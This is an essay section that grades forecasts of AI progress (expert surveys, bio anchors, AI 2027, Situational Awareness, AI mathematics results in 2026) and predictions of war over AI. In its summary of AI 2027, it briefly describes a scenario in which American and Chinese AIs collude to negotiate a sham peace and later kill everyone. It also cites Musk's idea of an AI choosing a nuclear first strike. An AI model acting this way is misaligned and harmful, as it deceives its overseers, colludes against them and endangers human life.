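Many of the surveys' forecasts for particular tasks can already be checked, unlike their dates for human-level AI. In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), Alexander graded 32 of them. He thought the 2016 panel had done remarkably well, with six milestones arriving earlier than its median and six later. The 2022 panel did badly. Nine milestones arrived before its median and none after, and eight of the nine came earlier than the panel had thought at all likely. Some had happened before the survey, such as an AI beating top poker players in 2019, which the panel expected in 2027. Five more came with ChatGPT three months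 after the survey, though the panel had expected them to take four to ten years.

| Milestone | 2016 median | 2022 median | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Beat the best humans at the video game Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | 2021–22 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |
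| Match top competitors in the Putnam, a hard university math contest | 2051 | 2027 | 2025 |
| Prove theorems worthy of top math journals | 2066 | 2037 | By 2026 |

Alexander's praise for the 2016 panel was premature. Of the nine milestones the panel had expected before 2023, AI reached one on time and three no more than about a year late, and had not reached the other five when he wrote. Those five included folding laundry and three video games. The panel was too optimistic about these tasks but far too pessimistic about mathematics, as shown in the last two rows of the table, which Alexander couldn't grade in 2023. In 2025 a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 118 out of 120 on a recent Putnam paper, on which the best human had scored 90. The panel's median date for journal-worthy theorems was about forty years too late.

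In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, as an example of a problem whose solution nobody could sensibly date, though they thought its age hinted that a proof wasn't close. Researchers proved it with AI in November 2026. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a million-dollar reward. In a 2025 survey described in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a quarter of the experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving one of these problems by 2040, and another quarter gave it only 30%. The first forecast has a Brier score of 0.04 and the second 0.49, where lower is better.

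Alexander suspects that many respondents gave whatever wait sounded reasonable. If they always say six years for a task that seems "hard but not impossible", the same answer can prove accurate in the 2016 survey and badly wrong in the 2022 one. Between the two surveys, the predicted date for the typical milestone moved three years later, halfway between no change and the six-year shift that repeating the original wait would have produced. The 2022 panel also predicted the order of the tasks poorly, since those it expected soonest were only slightly more likely to be the ones AI did first.

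Experienced forecasters have also changed their predictions a lot. On Metaculus, a website where thousands of people predict events and are scored, the forecast for when an AI could pass a set of general tests started at 2055, dropped to 2033 after OpenAI released GPT-3, rose again, and fell sharply in April 2022. Many users cited Google's PaLM paper, which had also caused the alarm in that month's retracted LessWrong post. Alexander noted that PaLM mostly confirmed what earlier work had suggested, so a steady forecaster should have had less reason to change their estimate.

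### The newest survey

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. To count as AGI, a system on sale to the public had to outperform 90% of professionals at nearly all the useful non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. More than half of the panel also had to agree that such a system existed.

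The median expert thought there was an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it did happen, expected it in 2050. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a date of 2047. News stories could easily leave out the "if". With an 80% chance of AGI this century and even odds that it comes by 2050 if it comes at all, the overall chance by 2050 is about 40%. Taking the expert figures at face value, the overall chance would reach 50% in the late 2050s.

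By contrast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted in November that AI better than the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. Part of the gap comes from the definitions, since the panel's AGI would have to do many jobs besides AI research. The rest comes from disagreement about how quickly the automation of those other jobs would follow.

### Bio anchors

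The best-known attempt to calculate a date, instead of asking people for one, turned out to be too cautious. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, published a report on when "transformative AI", which can do everything as well as humans, would arrive. People call it "bio anchors" because it uses comparisons with biology to estimate how much computation such an AI would need.

Cotra measured training computation in FLOPs, or single arithmetic operations. GPT-3, the most advanced AI of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOPs to train. Nobody knew how many a human-level AI would take, so Cotra made several estimates. Some started from the computing power of the human brain and differed in the length of the tasks the AI would have to learn to plan, from seconds to years. A far higher estimate counted the computation done by all animal brains over the course of evolution. She weighted the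 estimates and combined them.

Cotra then forecast how much computation developers would be able to use each year. This depended on how much money they would spend, how much computation a dollar would buy, and how efficiently their algorithms would use it. The product of the three is called effective compute. If the target is R, today's largest training run is C, and effective compute multiplies by g each year, the wait in years is

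log(R / C) / log(g)

Suppose that human-level AI needs a trillion times as much effective compute as GPT-3, an increase of 12 orders of magnitude. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, or 0.556 orders of magnitude, that would take about 22 years from 2020, until 2042. If it grows 10.7-fold a year, it would take just under 12 years, until 2032. In her own calculation, Cotra used a range of targets, assumed that spending couldn't keep growing so fast, and estimated even odds by about 2052.

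The two growth rates in this example come from *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective that Alexander published on Astral Codex Ten in 2026. Cotra's figures, and those in Tom Davidson's updated version of her model, implied growth of about 3.6-fold a year. The research group Epoch AI measured 10.7-fold. Cotra was close on spending and on the price of computation, even though she made the forecast before the boom in data centers. Most of the error came from algorithms, which she had expected to become about 30% more efficient each year. Their efficiency instead tripled each year.

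Her main evidence was a study of image-recognition programs, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 program had fallen 44-fold in seven years, an efficiency gain of about 70% a year. Cotra lowered the figure because she thought progress would be slower on a broad task than on a narrow one with a clear test. Later research suggested the opposite, because hard tasks leave more room for improvement. But lowering the figure explains only about a third of the error, since even 70% was far too low. She had warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model.

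When the analyst John Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's version, its date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030. Alexander concludes that the method was sound but the date was about twenty years too late. Cotra had moved her median to 2040 by 2022, partly because GPT models impressed her more than she expected.

Critics in the early 2020s had mostly attacked other parts of the report. Many mocked the evolution estimate, but Alexander found that removing the strangest estimates barely changes the result, because the high and low ones cancel out. Yudkowsky expected researchers to discover a new approach to AI that would make the calculation irrelevant. That hasn't happened, though he was right to argue that there was more than one way for AI to arrive before the 2050s. The blogger Nostalgebraist came closest to the real problem. He complained that such an elaborate model depended on one or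 two guesses, and mentioned in passing that the forecast for algorithms rested on a single paper. Marius Hobbhahn, who later ran the safety group Apollo Research, objected that Cotra had used single values for quantities she was very unsure of, which made the final range of dates too narrow. The report gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the ones most forecasters now favor.

The "twenty years" in Alexander's verdict compares Cotra's original median with other people's forecasts, including those of his *AI 2027* co-authors. AGI hasn't arrived, and if it comes in 2052, that median will have been exactly right. The error in the growth rate is better established, because Epoch measured the actual rate.

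## How accurate have recent forecasts of AI progress been?

Many forecasts about the next few years of AI can now be checked, unlike the dates predicted for AGI. The largest set comes from a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity run by the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how well people predict. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on those threats. They were given 172 questions, 38 of which now have known outcomes. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities participants had assigned to the results AI later achieved on four tests.

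| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups greatly underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters especially. Rapid improvement in language models lay behind all four errors, so they aren't independent. But both groups overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million tons and the experts' was 0.60 million, while the actual figure was 0.01 million.

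Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. Individually, however, their members did not beat two mechanical rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The institute points out that such rules do well on questions about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, as many of these were. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical participant's, but it didn't beat the trend rule.

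The institute also checked whether people with good short-term records in the tournament held a particular view of extinction risk. The median AI expert had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. The experts were less wrong about AI progress, but the correlation between individuals' accuracy and their estimates of risk was close to zero for every threat the institute checked. The accuracy scores cover carbon capture as well as AI, and 38 questions may be too few to reveal a weak link. For now, neither the worried nor the unworried can cite their record in this tournament as a reason to believe them about extinction.

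More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

### What people expected of 2025

Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered an AI Digest survey about what the year would bring. AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, recruited them mainly through X and its newsletter. Most had some experience of AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

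Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results.

| Measure | At the start | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing problems in real software) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (professional hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
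| FrontierMath (extremely hard math problems) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasts for the five benchmarks were good. Two were almost exact, one was somewhat high, and only the forecast for Cybench was far too low. Some respondents had assumed that companies would avoid reporting high hacking scores, which might bring unwelcome scrutiny.

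The forecasts about the wider world were less accurate. Respondents underestimated revenue, partly because the survey gave them an OpenAI figure that was several months old. The true starting point was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and it grew almost fivefold. Even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion. Respondents also expected more than three times as much public concern about technology as polls later showed.

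Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for hacking, 65% for acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score for those forecasts is 0.26, marginally worse than answering 50% each time, and most of the error came from the weapons question. Many respondents had doubted that a model could give real help to people with only basic training.

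People who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The later group did slightly better, by a margin that could easily be chance. Benchmarks may not separate the groups because the groups disagree about what the scores mean. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, can expect fast progress on benchmarks and still think AGI is decades away, because he doubts that high scores mean a machine is close to doing a whole job. The revenue figures are some evidence against his view, because customers were paying for AI sooner than even these enthusiasts had predicted.

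Epoch wrote its analysis of the survey with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. The survey's organizers therefore helped grade it, as did a group whose view of the future the survey was meant to track. Most of the correct answers are published scores or sales figures, which leaves little room for favoritism.

Forecasters underestimated AI again in 2026. The research group METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of the software tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take a human expert. In April the longest horizon at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey, experts predicted that it would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and superforecasters predicted 3.5. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

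### Grading *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project treats *AI 2027* as a forecasting method as well as a story. The group writes out a detailed path, later checks whether events still resemble it, and estimates how fast the world is moving along it. It then adjusts its predicted dates to match that pace.

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), published in February, put progress on measurable predictions at about 65% of the pace in the story. In the story, AI that outperforms a leading lab's best programmers arrives in March 2027, about 24 months after publication. At 75% of that pace, the same path takes

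24 / 0.75 = 32 months

which moves the event to around the end of 2027. At 65% it takes 37 months. A slow pace is hard to notice early on because the delay builds up gradually. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside review from that autumn, found that everything the story had scheduled for August had essentially happened by the end of September. The reviewer called this one month behind and was impressed. Five months of story in six months of real time is a pace of 83%, which would put the March 2027 milestone about five months late.

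The 65% average combines very different results. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion at the end of 2025, slightly more than the $18 billion in the story. The leading company's valuation reached $500 billion in October, rather than in June as the story had predicted. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% at the start to 74.5% in mid-2025, compared with 85% in the story. Progress on METR's time horizons was 104% of the predicted pace when measured against the path the group's model implied, and 66% when measured against the path on a graph the group had published with a mistake in it.

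The weakest result was on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up AI research. Uplift matters most to the story because the intelligence explosion depends on it. The group had since lowered its estimate of uplift in early 2025, so its estimate for the end of that year was only about as high as the story had assumed for the start. A person who cared mainly about recursive self-improvement could reasonably have concluded in February that *AI 2027* was doing worse than 65%.

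The group graded its own predictions, and the result depended on how it averaged them. Averaging by category gave 58–66%. Weighting all 15 predictions equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of them concerned computing power, and the group reasonably didn't want that topic to dominate. It also published a spreadsheet of its grades so that others could check them.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised the estimate to 70–90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Some of the increase came from real events, such as revenue growth, but they had also stopped counting the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included the poor result on SWE-bench, and the computing predictions for late 2025. The change in the estimate therefore doesn't show by itself how much progress had sped up.

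The story's descriptions are harder to grade than its numbers. In February the group judged most of them to be on pace, including a passage in which AI agents amaze people in demonstrations but bungle ordinary tasks. It admitted that another passage, on how companies train models to follow a written specification, was an easy prediction because it was already true when they wrote it. The group said the story was clearly wrong to put its leading company three to nine months ahead of its American rivals, since the real lead was two months at most. By August the story had also been wrong about China, which hadn't merged its AI companies into one national project, and about the American labs, which were less secure than it had described.

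### Why the authors' dates moved both ways

Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their own forecasts later during 2025, as the dates in their scenario, AI 2027, arrived. By January 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder, an AI that a lab would choose to keep over its human programmers, was late 2029, and Lifland's was early 2032. The change was smaller than it seemed to newspapers that had treated 2027 as a firm date.

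Many other people moved in the same direction. On Metaculus, the forecast for AGI went from July 2031 to November 2033 during 2025. 80,000 Hours (2026) gives several reasons. Companies had trained new "reasoning" models on problems with checkable answers, such as math and coding, and people in the industry had hoped the skill would carry over to messier work, such as organizing an event, but it mostly didn't. More than two-thirds of the improvement also seems to have come from giving the models longer to think. Companies could do that cheaply once, but there weren't enough chips to multiply thinking time by another ten or a hundred. The first *AI 2027* forecasting model also didn't account for AI research getting harder as the easy discoveries run out, and allowing for this added a year or two to its dates.

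Measured progress didn't slow, despite those good arguments that it would. Epoch's index of AI ability, which combines many benchmarks, rose about twice as fast after April 2024 as before. 80,000 Hours was itself unsure of the explanation, because companies have repeatedly exhausted one way of improving their models and then found another.

In April 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland again moved their forecast dates earlier, to mid-2028 and mid-2030 respectively. The AI Futures Project gave two main reasons. METR's data suggested that time horizons were doubling about every four months rather than every five and a half, and coding agents had become far more useful and popular. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Going from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings, so at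 a steady four months per doubling, this change alone makes his date about six months earlier, a third of his total revision.

FutureSearch, a forecasting company, worked on the original timeline forecast for *AI 2027* and was its most cautious contributor. It predicted that a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than the Automated Coder, would arrive in 2032. It expected research bottlenecks, the distractions of running a business and government intervention to slow the labs. According to FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), the other authors moved toward its forecast during 2025 and then "snapped back" in early 2026, while FutureSearch moved its own date by only one year, to 2031.

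FutureSearch revised its date partly because real events had begun to resemble the story in *AI 2027*. One of its comparisons is close. In the story, a model trained to write code also turns out to be good at hacking, and the company later keeps a stronger model to itself. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, using an ability that had emerged from general improvements in coding and reasoning. It restricted the model to about 40 organizations. Another comparison is looser. In the story, officials push "AI safety sympathizers" out of the leading project. The Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over how it could use the company's models, and a federal judge blocked the decision. Both involve safety and politics, but a reader who accepts matches this loose will find many in any detailed story. FutureSearch acknowledged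 that it couldn't measure how many of the details were right.

It is too early to say whether FutureSearch or Kokotajlo was closer, since neither date has arrived. Revising a forecast in both directions isn't a sign of bad forecasting. People could have predicted Musk's next revision because he kept postponing his date, but the direction of Kokotajlo's was much harder to guess. Still, when a median moves by about eighteen months in a single quarter, the exact year is too unstable to plan around.

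### A forecast from three numbers

By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead preferred to forecast the Automated Coder from uplift in coding, the factor by which AI speeds up a lab's programmers. They assumed that the gain, which is uplift minus one, doubles at regular intervals. If U is today's uplift, A is the uplift at which the Automated Coder arrives, and d is the doubling time, the wait is

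d × log₂((A − 1) / (U − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 today and 20 at the milestone, with the gain (uplift minus 1) doubling every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026, which puts the milestone in spring 2028.

The forecast date depends heavily on numbers that nobody knows well. Surveys of Anthropic's staff implied a doubling time of about 3.5 months, which would bring the date forward to late 2027. Anthropic's staff also reported an average uplift of 4, but a METR study of programmers found only 1.04 to 1.2. Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as a lower bound because METR thought its result was too low, since programmers who expected AI to help them had been less willing to join a study that might require them to work without it. With an uplift of 1.04 and a five-month doubling time, the date would be spring 2030.

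Kokotajlo gained some confidence because forecasts based on uplift, revenue and time horizons all gave him nearly the same date. But he had guessed the inputs to all three. Lifland and colleagues conceded that they might have unconsciously favored numbers that confirmed what they already believed.

### The November revision

Less than three months later, the group concluded that its model had been too slow. METR had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, examining internal data and interviewing staff. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), reports the main results. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined index had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the extra speed by October 2026. The acceleration due to AI is then

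1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72

or about 1.7 times the old pace. Even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. According to Lifland and colleagues, it was five months ahead of the story in *AI 2027*, on the very measure where the story had looked weakest in February.

All the authors now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. They define this as AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without it. They put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%. Several simple extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028 for the AI researcher, and the group's full model, restricted to runs that matched METR's estimate, gave February 2027. Most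 of these methods rely on METR's report or on Anthropic's statements about itself, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

METR stressed that the 80% was a very uncertain guess, and it removed from the public version its evidence that growth in computing power couldn't explain the faster progress. The 1.9 also depends on assumptions about how difficult the test questions are, and other assumptions gave METR values from 1.1 to 2.9. At 1.1, the same calculation gives an acceleration due to AI of only 8%. METR published within days because it thought the matter was urgent, and warned that its modeling might contain mistakes.

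According to the Chinese headline, Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had "changed his tune". As the article explains, he had moved a median that was already close. In August he had given even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. The new forecast is much easier to test. If 2027 ends with no such AI and no deliberate slowdown, the forecasters will have been wrong about something they called likely.

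### *Situational Awareness* after two years

*Situational Awareness*, an essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024 after leaving OpenAI, called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". In mid-2026 the owner of a website that tracks the essay's predictions graded eight of them, rating three as on track, one as wrong, two as still open and two as too early to judge.

Aschenbrenner did best on the growth of the industry. He expected computing power and algorithms each to contribute about half an order of magnitude a year, so that effective compute would grow tenfold annually. That is close to the rate Epoch measured and far above the one in Cotra's 2020 report. He had four more years of data than she did, but many people with the same data as he had expected slower growth. Investment exceeded even his projections, but revenue was behind the roughly $100 billion a year he had sketched.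 He also predicted that models would outdo college graduates at a wide range of office work by 2025 or 2026. The grader counted this as on track because leading models scored about 83% on a benchmark of such work, which is a generous standard for a claim about jobs.

He was clearly wrong to expect freely downloadable models to fade away as American companies kept their best methods secret. In mid-2026, the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3.7 Max were three to six months behind the leading American ones and cost far less. This undermines his argument that the United States could win a race with China by guarding its secrets. When someone objected that the open models were still well behind the frontier, the grader accepted that the forecast wasn't wrong by a huge margin, but replied that secrecy protects little if anyone can download a comparable model a few months later.

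The two open predictions are that AI will be able to do the work of an AI researcher by 2027 and that the US government will start its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028. These matter most to the essay's argument, so three hits out of eight are weak evidence of whether Aschenbrenner was right overall. The grader acknowledged that the most concrete claims are the easiest to grade, which favors an author who is good with numbers.

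### The mathematics of 2026

Forecasters have underestimated AI most clearly in mathematics. In August and September 2025, after the Olympiad gold medals that July, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel about a much harder test, whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem or substantially help to solve one. The median expert gave this a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040 (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025).

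Two of the problems were solved within about fifteen months. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for how liquids and gases flow. On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. By the next day, independent mathematicians had confirmed it with several checking programs.

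If these results count, the experts' 10% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.81, close to the worst possible. Some of them had given low figures because the prize rules require at least two years between publication and payment, which they thought made an early date almost impossible however good AI became. Others doubted AI's abilities. One wrote that current systems couldn't do creative mathematics of this kind at all, and that their new results would be very easy for top mathematicians.

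Panelists who gave high probabilities had often relied on Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In January 2025 he said that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, later identified as Navier-Stokes, and would do so within a year to eighteen months. A rival company solved it about two months after his deadline. More cautious panelists dismissed such statements as corporate talk, and one cited the president of the institute that offers the prizes, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from contributing anything serious. Despite his commercial interest, Hassabis was a better guide on this question than the neutral institute president.

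Successes make headlines and failures usually don't, so two famous solutions could give a misleading impression of how often AI solves hard problems. A fuller picture comes from OpenAI's October 6 results on 372 open problems from nearly every area of mathematics. Its model fully solved 63% of them and solved special cases of another 27%. But Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to the model, so it fully solved about 6% of the problems it tried. Each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. At that cost, a model that fails on most hard problems can still transform a field.

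*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them, not by how solvable they seemed. It found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the six months to early December, more than from 1992 to 2025. The earlier record for a single year was four. Counterexamples, which are sometimes easier than general proofs, made up only a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

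Mathematicians were as surprised as the forecasters. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected their responses in the days after OpenAI's release. Tim Santens wrote that he had thought one result, a partial version of the Riemann hypothesis, was "complete science fiction". The full result followed six weeks later.

These results are strong evidence against forecasts of slow AI progress in mathematics, but weaker evidence about when AGI will arrive. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, though he had no doubt that some would come once people understood the ideas. Models also get immediate feedback in mathematics that they lack in most work, because a computer can check a proof. The tests behind METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic mostly have clear goals and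 checkable results too. Forecasts that AI will soon automate all white-collar work assume that progress will be as fast in jobs where answers are harder to check, but the gains of the 2025 reasoning models mostly did not carry over to such jobs.

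## How have predictions of catastrophic war fared?

Some people in the AI debate expect countries to fight over AI itself. Others, including several who work on AI risk, forecast nuclear or great-power war for older reasons, such as a crisis over Ukraine or Taiwan. So far no country has gone to war to win or stop the AI race, and none has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. This doesn't prove most of the forecasters wrong, because they gave a probability well below 50% or set no deadline.

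### Wars over AI

In September 2017 Elon Musk wrote on Twitter that competition between countries over AI was the "most likely cause of WW3 imo". Three days earlier, the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, had said that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. Musk added that the war might begin with an AI deciding that a first strike offered the best chance of victory. He gave no date or probability. Read literally, his post only ranks the possible causes of a world war, so it could be right even if such a war is very unlikely.

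In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner described how the competition could turn violent. In his scenario, AI that can do AI research builds superintelligence by about the end of the decade, and superintelligence then packs decades of military research into a few years. A country with a lead of a year or two could beat its rival as easily as the American-led coalition beat Iraq in 1991, and might even be able to disable the rival's nuclear weapons. A country that sees itself falling behind therefore has a reason to strike early, like the Terrans in de Garis's artilect war. He predicted that the late 2020s would bring an all-out race with China or, "if we're unlucky, an all-out war". He gave no probability for the war, and the period he had in mind has only just begun.

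Aschenbrenner's forecast that American companies could keep their best methods to themselves has already failed. This could make war less likely, because a country only a few months behind can expect to catch up and so has less reason to attack. But he also thought the danger would be greatest if the United States and China were neck and neck.

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argued that a government would see a rival's superintelligence as a threat to its survival, whether the rival used it to dominate everyone or lost control of it. The government would therefore try to stop the project, first through spying and covert sabotage of training runs, then, if that failed, through open cyberattacks and finally by bombing data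 centers. Since every government knows this, they reasoned, none should dare to rush to build superintelligence. They called this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and thought the leading AI powers were already in it.

They gave no date or probability either, but their argument implies that sabotage should begin once a country gets close. By December 2026 there was no public evidence that a government had sabotaged a rival's AI project for this reason. But covert sabotage might leave no public trace, because a corrupted training run can look like an ordinary engineering failure. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* calls the strategy compelling but proposes mutual restraint and reassurance instead of threats to attack.

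In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash of the research organization RAND examined what would lead a government to launch a preventive attack. In a passage quoted by Import AI (2025), they write that leaders would have to believe that AGI was about to shift power decisively and permanently, leaving them at the mercy of enemies committed to destroying them, and that force could prevent this without setting off a general war that might be just as bad. Then "they might roll the iron dice". An attack also makes little sense if AGI development doesn't depend on a few vulnerable sites. According to RAND's summary, uncertainty about AGI can make leaders more fearful, but it can also discourage them from taking a great risk against an unclear danger.

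History supports the condition about general war. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States struck Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. American officials also considered attacking China's nuclear program in the early 1960s but decided against it. Governments do attack to keep a rival from getting a powerful weapon, but they have mostly chosen targets that, unlike China and the United States today, couldn't hit back with nuclear weapons.

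*AI 2027* has the most detailed storyline. In mid-2026 the Chinese government merges its companies' AI research into one national project. Early in 2027 Chinese spies steal the leading American model, the United States responds with cyberattacks, and both countries move forces toward Taiwan. As the American lead grows, China considers attacking Taiwan, and the Pentagon draws up plans to bomb Chinese data centers. The threat of war mainly serves to explain why neither government slows its AI development, and war never breaks out. In the darker of the two endings, the two countries' AIs negotiate a sham peace and later kill everyone.

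The political part of this story is behind schedule. In August 2026 its authors wrote that they would probably have heard by then if China had consolidated its AI projects, though they added that they weren't China experts. The technical part was closer to what happened. Chinese models were about four months behind the best American ones on one index, compared with about six in the story. If China can stay that close without a national project, it has less reason to start one, or to risk a confrontation by stealing a model, which doesn't happen in the story until early 2027.

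### What the experts of 2005 expected

Forecasts of nuclear war have a longer record. In 2005 US Senator Richard Lugar, who had helped create the American program for dismantling Soviet weapons, asked 132 security experts about the risk of attacks with weapons of mass destruction, and 85 replied. *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005) reports a median estimate of a 10% chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within five years and 20% within ten. The averages were higher, at 16.4% and 29.2%, because a few respondents gave much higher estimates.

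No nuclear attack had happened by 2015, so the 20% forecast has a good Brier score, 0.04. Late in 2009, a post on the nuclear weapons blog Arms Control Wonk (2009) wrongly suggested that the five-year estimates could be valid only if 2010 was a terrible year. A 10% risk leaves a 90% chance that nothing happens. Lugar also estimated that the chance of some attack with a nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapon could be as high as 70% over ten years. Such an attack arguably happened in August 2013, when rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in the suburbs of Damascus.

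The experts were most wrong about the spread of nuclear weapons. Their median forecast was four new nuclear-armed countries within ten years and six within twenty. Only one has emerged, North Korea, which carried out its first test in 2006. Earlier specialists did better on this subject. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts* (Tetlock and colleagues, 2023) scored predictions from 1988 and 1997 that could not be fully checked until 2022. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change.

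Some individual experts were much more alarmed than the Lugar group. In 2007 the physicist Richard Garwin, who had helped design the first hydrogen bomb, told members of Congress that he saw a 20% chance of a nuclear explosion in the next year, though he said it could be 10%. In Arms Control Wonk (2007), Jeffrey Lewis pointed out that 20% a year compounds to nearly 90% over ten years, and said he would have put the risk at about 2%. The chance of reaching December 2026 without an explosion would have been about 1% at a constant risk of 20% a year, compared with 67% at 2% a year. The record fits Lewis's figure far better than a lasting risk of 20%, though Garwin spoke only about the coming year.

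### The alarms of 2022

Many good forecasters failed to predict Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. One member of Samotsvety (2022), a team with a strong forecasting record, recalled a review finding that the superforecasters who missed the invasion had relied too much on certain base rates (how often such events had happened before) and had underestimated Putin's willingness to take major risks.

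Two weeks after the invasion, Samotsvety assessed whether people should leave large cities. Eight forecasters put the risk of dying from a nuclear explosion in London over the next month at 24 in a million, and the team advised against leaving. Scoblic (2022), a specialist on nuclear weapons, called the team's reasoning questionable in *Nuclear expert comment on Samotsvety nuclear risk forecast*. With many caveats, he put the chance of a nuclear exchange between Russia and NATO in the next month at 5%, compared with Samotsvety's 0.067%. No exchange occurred that month, which was the likely outcome under either estimate.

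The alarm peaked that autumn, as Ukraine recaptured territory. The journalist Bob Woodward later reported that US intelligence saw a 50% chance of Putin ordering the use of tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons if Ukrainian forces encircled the Russian troops in Kherson. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) quotes this estimate. The Russians withdrew from the city in November before anyone could encircle them, so nobody can say whether 50% was too high.

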